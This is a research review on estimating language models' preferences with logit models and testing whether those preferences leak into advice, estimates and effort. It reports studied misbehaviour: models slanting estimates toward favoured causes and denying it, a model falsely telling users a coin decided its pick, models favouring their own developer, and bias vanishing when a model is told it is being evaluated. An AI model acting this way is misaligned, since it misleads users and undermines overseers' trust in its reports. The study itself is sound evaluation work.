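Repeated answers to the same menu provide less evidence about β than the same number of independent answers, because whatever the logit misses about that menu, such as an awkward phrase in one description, affects all of them. If a study collects 20 answers to each of 50 menus, and the unexplained parts of answers to the same menu correlate at 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much evidence as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 95, independent ones. At temperature zero, the repeated answers will be nearly identical, so the study will effectively have little more than 50 observations.

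Ordinary standard errors ignore this and will be far too small. A simple remedy is to draw 50 whole menus at random with replacement, refit the logit, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much β varies. Resampling tasks instead is stricter, because each task usually appears in several menus.

Even when β is precisely estimated, u may add little to the logit's predictions. To check, researchers can fit the logit with and without u on some of the menus and compare how well the two versions predict choices on the rest. Both versions should include the same position terms and features. The usual score is log loss (lower is better), the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the logit gave to the option the model chose.

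In the worked menu with α = 0 and β = 1, the expected loss is 0.906 with the stated utilities u and 1.074 without them. With β = 0.2, the figures are 1.091 and 1.098. A large study could easily show that a β of 0.2 differs from zero, but including u would hardly improve the predictions. All the answers to a menu must go on the same side of the train-test split, or the logit will score better on the test because it was fitted to answers from the same menu.

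### Near-duplicate tasks

Adding a fourth option to the worked menu would also leave the ratio of 4.48 unchanged, because the new option increases only the denominator that the story and the list share. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It lets researchers combine data from different menus, but according to the manual for the statistics package Stata, it holds only if the random parts are independent across options.

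Near-duplicates break that condition. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) gives the standard example, in which commuters choose between a car and a blue bus. If half of them drive and a bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, IIA implies that the share of drivers falls to a third, even though the new bus gives drivers no reason to stop driving.

The same thing happens with tasks. If a second story, also with a stated utility of 1.0, is added to the worked menu, the logit predicts that the model will pick each story 38.6% of the time, the list 8.6% and the opt-out 14.2%. But if the model treats the stories as interchangeable, they should split the first story's original 62.9%, leaving the list at 14.0% and the opt-out at 23.1%. Fitting the logit to those choices would give β = 0.54 and α = −0.23. These estimates would wrongly suggest that the model's choices now depended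 less on its stated preferences and that it had become less willing to work.

The standard remedy is a nested logit, which Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, introduces through the same bus example. The researcher groups similar options into a nest and allows their random parts to be correlated. The nest competes with the other options using the weight

(Σ e^(V/λ))^λ,

where the sum covers the options in the nest and λ lies between 0 and 1. For two identical stories, this equals 2^λ · e^V. At λ = 1 they count as two separate options, as in the ordinary logit, and as λ approaches 0 they count as one. The data determine λ. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, offer another solution, which replaces the Gumbel distribution with normal distributions that can be correlated.

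For a new experiment, it is easier to keep near-duplicates out of the same menu. Even then, every task requires work and the opt-out doesn't. If the model's willingness to work varies from trial to trial, the random parts of the tasks' utilities will rise and fall together, and the tasks may need their own nest. Showing the same two tasks with and without a third option tests whether the ratio of their choice probabilities stays constant.

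### Portfolio choices from token probabilities

Language models choose their next token by a rule with exactly the form of a conditional logit. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts them into probabilities with the formula e^(V_i) / Σ e^(V_j). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves the equivalence with the derivation given above. The scores correspond to V, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. With an open-weight model, researchers can read the scores for "A" and "B" directly, so a single run gives the choice probabilities without sampling.

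Any set of positive probabilities fits the formula for some set of scores, so the equivalence isn't evidence of a preference. An experiment has to test whether the scores depend on the options in the same way from one menu to the next.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, seven of them open-weight, to choose between two investment portfolios, showing every menu in both orders. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They fitted the utility function μ − r(σ² + μ²), where r is the weight on risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, with r between about 0.003 and 0.011. A chooser with r = 0.0043 is indifferent between an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 20% and an expected return of 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. One at the low end of the range takes the riskier portfolio, and one at the high end takes the safer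 one.

The differences between models are less reliable than this suggests. Ministral 3 8B had the highest figure, 0.0114, but it fell to 0.0043 with either of two other prompt wordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, r was 0.0091 with the main wording and 0.0002 when the options appeared in a compact table. Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

The fitted scale also varied almost fortyfold. One extra unit of utility multiplied Gemma 4's odds of choosing a portfolio by 4.4 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.04. Comparing raw coefficients between these two models would therefore be meaningless, but r can be compared because it is a ratio and doesn't depend on the scale.

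Position mattered most when the options were close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often an open-weight model chose the same slot after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal fitted utility. A fixed bonus for one position would produce this pattern. Buchanan and Foster state in their main text that position bias appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence, but the 14% figure contradicts this.

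Even without position bias, a choice between two tasks with almost equal stated utilities would provide little information about β. When β is near 1, the most informative gap in stated utility is about 2.4, at which the model should take the preferred task about 92% of the time.

The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should leave the odds between those two unchanged. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, and the scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. But the score also depends on each model's scale. Gemma 4's score corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, which equals about 1.8 units of utility. Llama's corresponds to a change of only 17%, but because its scale is tiny, this equals about 4.2 units. These conversions are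 rough because each score is an average over many menus, but they reverse the ranking of the two models.

The study also includes a positive control, in which the researchers knew the right answer. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have risk weights of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and on new menus the method estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are close to their targets. The paper reports that the targets fall inside the 95% intervals, but the standard errors are so small that neither does.

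The prompt describes the options as "your annual financial portfolio", so the study measures the model's own default attitude to risk when it takes the role of a hypothetical investor.

### Costs implied by medical decisions

Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A model that sends a patient home may assign illness a low probability, or may put little weight on missing it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by asking a model in one conversation how likely a patient is to have a condition, and in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

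If p is the stated probability of illness, the expected costs of diagnosing the condition, ruling it out and deferring are (1 − p) × c_FP, p × c_FN and c_defer, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. The researchers used the negative of each expected cost as the utility in a conditional logit and estimated the three cost parameters from the decisions. They interpret only ratios of these parameters, such as c_FN / c_FP. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and deferring 0.5. At p = 0.2, diagnosing the condition and ruling it out each have an expected cost of 0.8, so deferring is best. At p = 0.05, ruling it out is best, with an expected cost of 0.2.

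Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the stated costs matched 24% to 60%. They conclude that revealed preferences describe actions substantially better than stated ones.

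This holds for three of the four models. For Llama, the fitted costs matched 61.3% of decisions, only slightly more than the 60.4% matched by the costs it reported for individual cases. The comparison also favours the fitted costs, since the researchers appear to have scored them on the same decisions they used to fit them. This advantage is probably small with so few parameters. A bigger concern is that in some settings the models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero predicts those decisions without showing how a model weighs one error against another. Comparing the fitted costs with the rule "always defer" would show how much they add.

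The wording of the decision prompt is also a problem. It asks whether the model *can* make a decision and counts "no" as deferring, so the answer may reflect the model's confidence more than how bad it considers each outcome. The sample answer is also "Can decide: No" in the basic prompt but "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supply a probability of illness. Yamin and colleagues found that the models deferred less when given a probability and interpret this as a change in the models' implied preferences, but the models may have partly copied the sample answer.

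The basic condition measures the model's own implied costs for each error. In another condition, the prompt specifies these costs, and the fitted ratios show whether the model adopts a user's preferences. The ratios usually moved in the right direction but often fell short of the target or overshot it. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, they moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings.

With menus of tasks, the same approach could help distinguish low confidence from dislike. Researchers would ask the model separately how likely it is to succeed at each task and add its answer to V.

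### Prices implied by hotel choices

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price and six other attributes. They converted the coefficients into willingness to pay, the highest extra price at which an attribute is still worth having, by dividing each non-price coefficient by the size of the price coefficient. The table shows some results in Hong Kong dollars per night, next to estimates from an earlier study of human guests.

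| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Room prices ran from 1,600 to 3,200 dollars, so no choice involved a price difference above 1,600. Llama's figures for club access and cancellation exceed that limit, so they are extrapolations. The table also leaves out four smaller models, which the researchers dropped because they tended to pick the first option, because the logit explained little of their behaviour, or because they seemed to prefer higher prices. The finding that models have interpretable willingness to pay is therefore based on models that were chosen partly because they showed it.

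The logit included a constant for the second option, but the results still depended on order. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in every menu, the estimated value of the view fell from 511 to 193 for Llama and rose from 116 to 365 for GPT-4o. Each fit used only 240 answers, all at temperature zero. The language model would give much the same answer if asked again, so the random term in the logit represents whatever the listed attributes fail to explain about each dilemma.

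Descriptions also had a large effect. Removing the phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. The researchers warn that hotels could exploit this by writing longer descriptions. But the phrase also specified what the club offers, and a club with breakfast is worth more than one with unspecified benefits. Padding the description with words that add no information would isolate the effect of length.

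The method broke down when one attribute dominated. When told that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Price then predicted every choice, so its fitted coefficient was infinite. When the user was on a business trip paid for by an employer, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to 92,562 dollars a night, because the calculation divides by the price coefficient, which was close to zero. Adding three examples of the user choosing the expensive room made the price coefficient positive, so willingness to pay no longer had a sensible meaning. Dividing β by a coefficient for length can inflate the result in the same way if the model barely responds to length.

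The prompt describes a user who relies on the assistant to make all their decisions, so these figures reflect what the model thinks suits an unspecified guest, a student or a business traveller, rather than what the model itself would like. An experiment on the model's own task preferences has to avoid this ambiguity. If a prompt asks an assistant to pick a task "for the user", a large β may show only that the model's stated ranking matches its idea of what users want.

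## Testing whether preferences shape advice and estimates

When a model chooses for a user, its own preferences should not affect the choice unless the user asks for them. Suppose a teacher asks whether pupils should practise alphabetical order by writing a short story or by sorting a list of words. Sorting is clearly the better exercise. If a model that prefers stories recommends the story anyway, the teacher gets bad advice and the pupils get less useful practice.

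Tests of advice don't depend on whether a task is a burden to the model, because slanted advice is bad for the person who gets it even if the model gains nothing by giving it.

The harm depends on people following the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to a language model, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. None of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison between the language model and no advice is the least conclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a £10 decrease to a £1 increase in donations. The experiment measured only how much people gave, so it can't show whether a recommendation would change *which* charity they chose.

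The researchers invented the users in the experiments below, so the consequences (donations and outings) are only described. But the advice is real in the sense that anyone who sent the same message could have received it.

### Why the ranking needs its own conversation

Researchers should measure the stated ranking and the advice in separate conversations. A model continues from the text it has already written, so if it has just named one charity as the better of two, it may recommend that charity because doing so is consistent with its earlier answer. A high correlation between ranking and advice would then show only that the model's answers are consistent within a conversation.

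Separate conversations can also hide a real link. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that earlier studies combined separate sessions with poorly matched contexts. Those studies also asked about broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people. The best approach is to start a new conversation but keep the instructions and options the same. As with choices between tasks, the two questions must still differ in substance.

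### Donation advice from five models

The largest test of advice is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, from the UK AI Security Institute. Slama and colleagues tested five models, using 72 entities that could receive donations. They asked each model about all 2,556 pairs five times, alternating the order, and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. The paper calls the models A to E and does not name them or the entities.

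They report the results as Elo scores, but each score is a rescaled count of wins. Every entity starts at 1,500 and gains or loses 32 points for each win above or below the 35.5 expected from 71 comparisons. A gap of 400 points therefore doesn't mean odds of ten to one, as it would with standard Elo scores. This doesn't affect the rank correlations below.

As a check, each model also ranked 36 of the entities by preference in a single reply. This ranking correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the one from pairwise comparisons. The models could sort the names alphabetically almost without error, and alphabetical order had almost no correlation with the preference ranking.

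In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. Another user had won $100,000 and asked how to divide it among the 36 entities. The table shows how the stated rankings correlated with this advice and with the other behaviours Slama and colleagues measured. For refusals, a positive figure means the model refused more often when a less-preferred entity was involved.

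| Behaviour | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on pairs | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Split of $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refusals to give advice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Refusals on reading questions | no refusals | no refusals | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

The correlations for advice on pairs are higher than the agreement between the two versions of the stated ranking, which suggests that much of the match comes from asking nearly the same question in the same format.

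The prompts support this reading. The preference question was which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". A lottery winner deciding where to donate probably wants to know much the same thing, so a model that rates one organisation as doing more good ought to recommend it. The prompt for dividing $100,000 was more explicit, with an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities. These results show that the models gave consistent opinions, but not that a preference overrode what the user wanted.

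The question about pairs also included the sentence "I understand that this is a subjective decision." Slama and colleagues added it because models often refused to answer, saying the choice was subjective. They concede that it may have given models implicit permission to use their own preferences. The models did act on their preferences without being instructed to, as the researchers emphasise, but the user had asked for the model's opinion and accepted in advance that it would be subjective.

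A more revealing test would give the user priorities that conflict with the model's ranking, such as supporting the organisation that works closest to home. A revised abstract on the institute's website mentions simulated users whose priorities match or conflict with the model's preferences, but gives no separate figures for the two groups.

The finding still matters in practice because many people will ask for advice in roughly these words, and each model will tend to recommend the same organisations to everyone who asks.

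### Refusing to give advice

In another run, Slama and colleagues repeated each request for advice up to 100 times, until the model named one of the two entities, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked low, but the size of the effect varied widely. When both entities were one standard deviation below average, Model A needed about one more attempt than it did for a pair of average entities, while Model D needed about 43 more.

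These refusals may reflect controversy more than preference. If some low-ranked entities are politically sensitive, training to stay neutral would produce the same correlation. The reasons given by Models C, D and E fit this explanation. They cited neutrality in 27–30% of refusals for the quarter of entities they ranked lowest, but in only 1–2% for the top quarter, where they almost always said that the decision was personal. Model B, however, cited neutrality in about 90% of refusals, regardless of the entity's rank.

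### Answering questions to earn a donation

Slama and colleagues tested whether preferences affect accuracy on reading questions, which, unlike requests for advice, have right answers. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 in a competition and promised to donate the prize to a named entity. If preferences affect performance, the model should make fewer mistakes when the prize would go to an entity it favours.

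Models B and C were more accurate for entities they preferred, but the effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Its correlation was still high, at 0.64, because correlation measures how consistently accuracy follows the ranking, however small the changes are. Every entity came with the same thousands of questions, so even a small trend could be detectable.

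Model D showed the opposite tendency, with a correlation of −0.24. This was not significant at the threshold Slama and colleagues had set in advance, but a further 3,270 questions gave a significant correlation of −0.29. Models A and E showed no significant relationship. The researchers had also decided beforehand that a positive effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

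Refusals on these questions were just as mixed. Model C refused more when a less-preferred entity stood to gain, and Model D refused more when a preferred one did. Model C was also more likely to object to cheating when it ranked the entity low. Helping someone in a competition is equally fair or unfair whoever gets the money, so this objection seems to have been partly an excuse.

The researchers then gave the models tools and harder tasks, again with a donation depending on success. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. To save computing time, they included only each model's five most and five least preferred entities. They found no significant effect for any model.

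This null result is weak evidence. Each model made 400 Cybench attempts for preferred entities and 400 for the others. If a model solved 80% of the tasks it attempted, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.5 percentage points. A study would need roughly 70,000 attempts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 points, which is the gap Model C showed on the reading questions. When Slama and colleagues reanalyzed the reading questions using only the same ten entities, Model B's effect was no longer significant.

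### Why the effects on performance were so weak

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may push models to answer well whoever benefits, so that preferences have little influence. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations, learned from training text, that produce consistent rankings without guiding action. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a comparable gap in GPT-4o, which strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour them when selecting candidates.

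The two explanations have different implications for safety. If helpfulness training suppresses the preferences, they could reappear where it is unclear what would help the user, or in models with less of that training. If the preferences are shallow associations, they may never matter much, although Slama and colleagues say their effects could grow as models get larger. Testing the same model at several stages of helpfulness training would help distinguish between these explanations.

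The reading test also gave the models very little opportunity to work harder for an entity they favoured, because they had to reply "True" or "False" with minimal reasoning. The agentic tasks did allow extra work, but that part of the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

### Random picks that follow stated liking

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the user's wishes are much clearer. A group of friends in Los Angeles can't agree on what to do and asks the model to choose between two activities completely at random, so the model's own preference should have no influence.

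In separate conversations, each model rated its liking for 100 activities from 0 to 100, twenty times each across five wordings. The activities included museum visits, hikes, strip clubs and bear hunting. The researchers then presented 10,000 random pairs and calculated the correlation between an activity's average rating and how often the model picked it. They did this with no tools, with a tool that returns the time to the microsecond, and with a tool that flips a fair coin.

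| Model | No tools | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

With 100 activities, a figure within about 0.2 of zero could easily be chance. Without tools, all four models favoured the activities they had said they liked. The Claude figures come from the second-highest reasoning setting, where Opus 4.7 usually answered without reasoning when it had no tools. At the highest setting, neither Claude model showed a bias.

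Models often looked at the time before choosing a rule for turning it into a choice, such as taking option 1 when the last digit is even. Fixing the rule first would have made every choice random. Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it used a rule that selected the mountain. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, but the model used a different one that selected the mountain again. A coin leaves less room for this because heads almost automatically means option 1.

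A correlation of 0.82 could arise even if nearly all the activities had selection rates between 40% and 60%, because each activity appeared in about 200 pairs, which is enough to measure small differences. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 picked its favourite 82% of the time.

The ratings might also reflect concern for the user. A model could rate a dangerous activity low, and avoid picking it, because someone might get hurt. To check, Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one rating predicts the picks after controlling for the other. The figures below are for picks without tools.

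| Model | Liking, allowing for welfare | Welfare, allowing for liking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Liking ratings better explain the picks of Opus 4.7 and Gemini, welfare ratings better explain those of Opus 4.8, and both help explain those of GPT-5.5. The two ratings are so closely related that Betley and colleagues don't rule out that the models acted out of concern for the user. But that motive would not excuse the behaviour, because the friends had asked for a random choice between legal activities.

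This is better evidence than the donation advice that stated preferences affect what users receive. Asking a model how much it likes an activity is quite different from asking it to pick one at random, and a model that really picked at random would have shown no correlation. Still, the ratings may be closer to approval than to taste, since a language model can't go on a hike and the low-rated activities tended to be controversial, risky or expensive.

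### Estimates with a donation at stake

The Donation Bet, another test in *Value Leakage*, uses estimation questions whose answers nobody can easily check, such as how many spots all living giraffes have in total. Betley and colleagues first asked each of nine such questions on its own and took the model's median answer as a threshold. They then added a note saying that the user had a bet with a friend, under which a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate exceeded the threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A counterfactual version swapped the two causes. In both versions, the user asked for the most accurate estimate possible.

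Mentioning a number can pull estimates towards it, but this happens in both versions and cancels out. An unbiased model should therefore land on the good side half the time. If a share b of answers is biased and always lands on the good side, and the rest split evenly, then

share on the good side = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2 × (share on the good side − 0.5).

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the leading models, at 0.16, with 58% of its estimates favouring the good cause. Thresholds at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the plain answers gave broadly similar results.

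The models' reasoning shows how some of this happens. In one run, the good cause would benefit if Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. The model first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions to get 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, where it stopped. Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate would not have helped the good cause. Stopping only once the answer is convenient biases the result, even though repeatedly checking an estimate isn't dishonest in itself.

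Choosing Activities compares behaviour with a stated preference. In the Donation Bet, Betley and colleagues instead infer a model's values from its behaviour, on the reasonable assumption that models favour good causes over bad ones. The user presumably favours good causes too, so a biased estimate could be an attempt to please the user.

Variants of the bet give some support to this alternative. When the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models leaned towards the user, though less than in the original test. Bias was at or near its highest when the loser had to run 200 metres naked, a penalty that has little to do with charity. When the bet was between two real charities, only the Claude models showed a bias, and only in two of the five pairs. They favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace, and UNICEF over the Red Cross. With 180 answers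 per model in each variant, the test could have missed a bias below about 0.15.

The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on what is at stake, and a figure of 0.8 for "good" against "bad" is a poor guide to how far an ordinary preference between charities would move an estimate. It also depends on the setting. The system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app cut the bias by more than half for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so estimates in the app may be less biased than the main figures suggest. Telling Opus 4.7 that the prompt was part of an evaluation removed almost all of its bias.

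### Advice that involves the model's own developer

Betley and colleagues also tested whether models favour the company that made them, a bias developers would especially want to rule out. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models did not favour OpenAI in this way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

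The models may have been judging whether that company was a good investment. In a second test, the company's name appeared only as a tag on a tweet, and the question was about AI progress at any company. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers that favoured Anthropic, which makes this explanation less likely. But both tests used only three wordings, so other wordings might give different results.

In the most realistic test, an engineer who is considering leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one asks for research papers on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's replies cited a well-known paper on how employees can reshape their jobs, compared with 15% when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper in terms more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. Each reply could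 look sound to the engineer, because the bias appears only when someone compares many replies.

Coding agents showed a similar pattern when they graded answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. Telling Claude Code to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed its bias on a set of chat questions. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on the chat questions but not on the proofs, and it needed a stricter instruction to become impartial.

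The researchers inferred the preference from the behaviour in all these tests, as in the Donation Bet. An exploratory experiment on how persistently models try to send money did collect stated ratings, but it concerns effort rather than advice.

### Whether the models disclosed the influence

A biased answer does less harm if the model admits the bias. Betley and colleagues had another model sort each piece of reasoning into four categories: admitting a bias, mentioning that one was possible, not mentioning it, or denying it. They couldn't tell whether any single answer was biased, so they assumed, in the models' favor, that the biased answers were the ones with the most candid reasoning.

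For example, suppose 90% of a model's estimates fall on the good side, so 80% of all its answers are biased. That 90% consists of 30% that admit the bias, 10% that mention it, 5% that say nothing about it and 45% that deny it, all as shares of the total. Even if every answer in the first three groups is biased, they account for only 45 of the 80 percentage points, so at least 35% of all answers must be biased and deny it.

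In the Donation Bet, the reasoning of Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often contained admissions that they were aiming for the good cause. Claude models' reasoning tended to contain assertions that they were ignoring the bet. Betley and colleagues mostly had access only to summaries of closed models' reasoning, but they checked Opus 4.8's full reasoning and found no admissions of the bias. The summariser had probably introduced some of the apparent admissions in the summaries. The final answers, which are what most users read, rarely mentioned the bias for any model.

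In Choosing Activities, models usually presented their picks as random. In some cases, a model openly settled on the preferred activity in its reasoning, then told the friends that a coin had decided. That is hard to explain as anything but a false statement. The denials in the Donation Bet are more ambiguous, because a model may intend to be accurate but be unable to detect that it is failing.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used a similar bet to test whether models recognise their own bias. The models were less likely to acknowledge bias in answers they had already given than to predict it in future ones. Asking a model afterwards whether its preferences affected its advice is therefore a poor substitute for changing the prompt and comparing the answers.

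### Why these results can't rank models

Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude models, so they were more likely to keep tests on which Claude did badly. Choosing Activities is an exception, since they tried it on GPT-5.4 first.

A low score is also ambiguous. GPT models may have shown little bias in the Donation Bet because they keep their values out of their estimates, or because they care less about where the donation goes. Choosing Activities reduces this problem by measuring liking separately. The Donation Bet could do the same if researchers first had each model rank real charities, then paired high-ranked charities with low-ranked ones as the stakes.

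## Testing whether preferences change effort

To test whether a model's preferences change how hard it works, researchers can compare its work on tasks it likes and dislikes, or keep the task the same and change what depends on doing it well. The second method isolates the effect of preferences better, because different tasks need different amounts of work regardless of what the model prefers.

### Ways of measuring effort

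Judged quality is the broadest measure. Judges, usually other models, compare two pieces of work without knowing which condition produced them. Their verdicts can depend on the order in which the pieces are shown and on their length, and they judge many pairs to be tied.

Accuracy can be scored without a judge, but it is hard to change. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models difficult multiple-choice questions with promises of up to a trillion dollars or threats such as kicking a puppy. Overall accuracy barely changed. Performance on single questions rose by up to 36 percentage points or fell by up to 35, but with 25 trials per question and thousands of comparisons, chance could produce swings that large. One prompt, a forwarded email threatening shutdown, made two Gemini models less accurate because they responded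 to the email instead of the question, so an incentive can change accuracy by distracting the model. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, accuracy on reading questions changed by less than one point.

Length is easy to count, but it depends more on a task's difficulty than on anything resembling willingness. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two open-weight models at three reasoning settings. Across tasks, the number of reasoning tokens correlated with human response times at about 0.89 at every setting, and the setting itself made little difference. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), where models assigned work to people or to AI, nine of ten models used fewer reasoning tokens when the stakes were high. The same doubts apply to Wang and colleagues' results on tedium, because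 they measured effort by counting tokens.

Researchers can also count how many times a model retries an action that keeps failing. Models differ widely in how often they retry, whatever is at stake. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where tools failed at random 15% of the time, GPT-5.4 eventually repeated 58.6% of failed actions, while the small model GPT-OSS 20B never repeated one immediately. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), two GPT models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of possible actions. Attempt counts are therefore best compared within one model and one prompt.

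The last option is to give a model a limited budget, such as 20 tool calls, and record how it divides them between two tasks. This measures relative effort, though a lopsided split may only reflect poor planning.

### Why a null result needs a positive control

If judges rate a model's essays equally good for an outcome it ranks high and one it ranks low, the outcome may not affect how hard the model tries. But the model may also be unable to write a better essay, or the judges may be unable to recognise one. Researchers can test the last two explanations with a positive control, which is a condition already known to change effort, such as an instruction to try harder. If the judges prefer the essays written under that instruction, the model can write better essays and the judges can recognise them.

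In the side experiments of Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models solved 57.7% of LiveCodeBench programming problems when a high-ranked outcome depended on success, 59.5% when a low-ranked one did, and 57.3% with no incentive. This test could hardly have detected an effect of preferences, because telling models to try their hardest had not raised their scores on this benchmark either. Zhou and Ackerman chose their main tasks because such instructions did improve the models' work on them.

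A good control also resembles the effect under investigation. An instruction to try harder shows that better work is possible and that judges notice it, but not that a sentence about a charity or a policy could ever produce better work. For a closer control, researchers could train a copy of a model to write slightly better when one particular outcome is at stake, then check that the experiment detects the planted preference. Buchanan and Foster's copies of Llama with known attitudes to risk served the same purpose for choices between portfolios.

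### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted each model's utilities for 136 to 168 outcomes in each of four domains. Three domains covered lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. These utilities predicted held-out choices very accurately.

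Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents ("postmortems"), and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third of the same domain. There were 75 pairs for each combination of the 7 models, 4 tasks and 4 domains, or 8,400 pairs in total.

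Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged each pair of texts in both orders. They received the task but not the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman used the majority verdict and left out ties.

The text written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the remaining comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. That text had no significant advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The table compares this result with three controls.

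| Comparison (share of wins for the first) | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked v. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Told to try harder v. not told | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" v. "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

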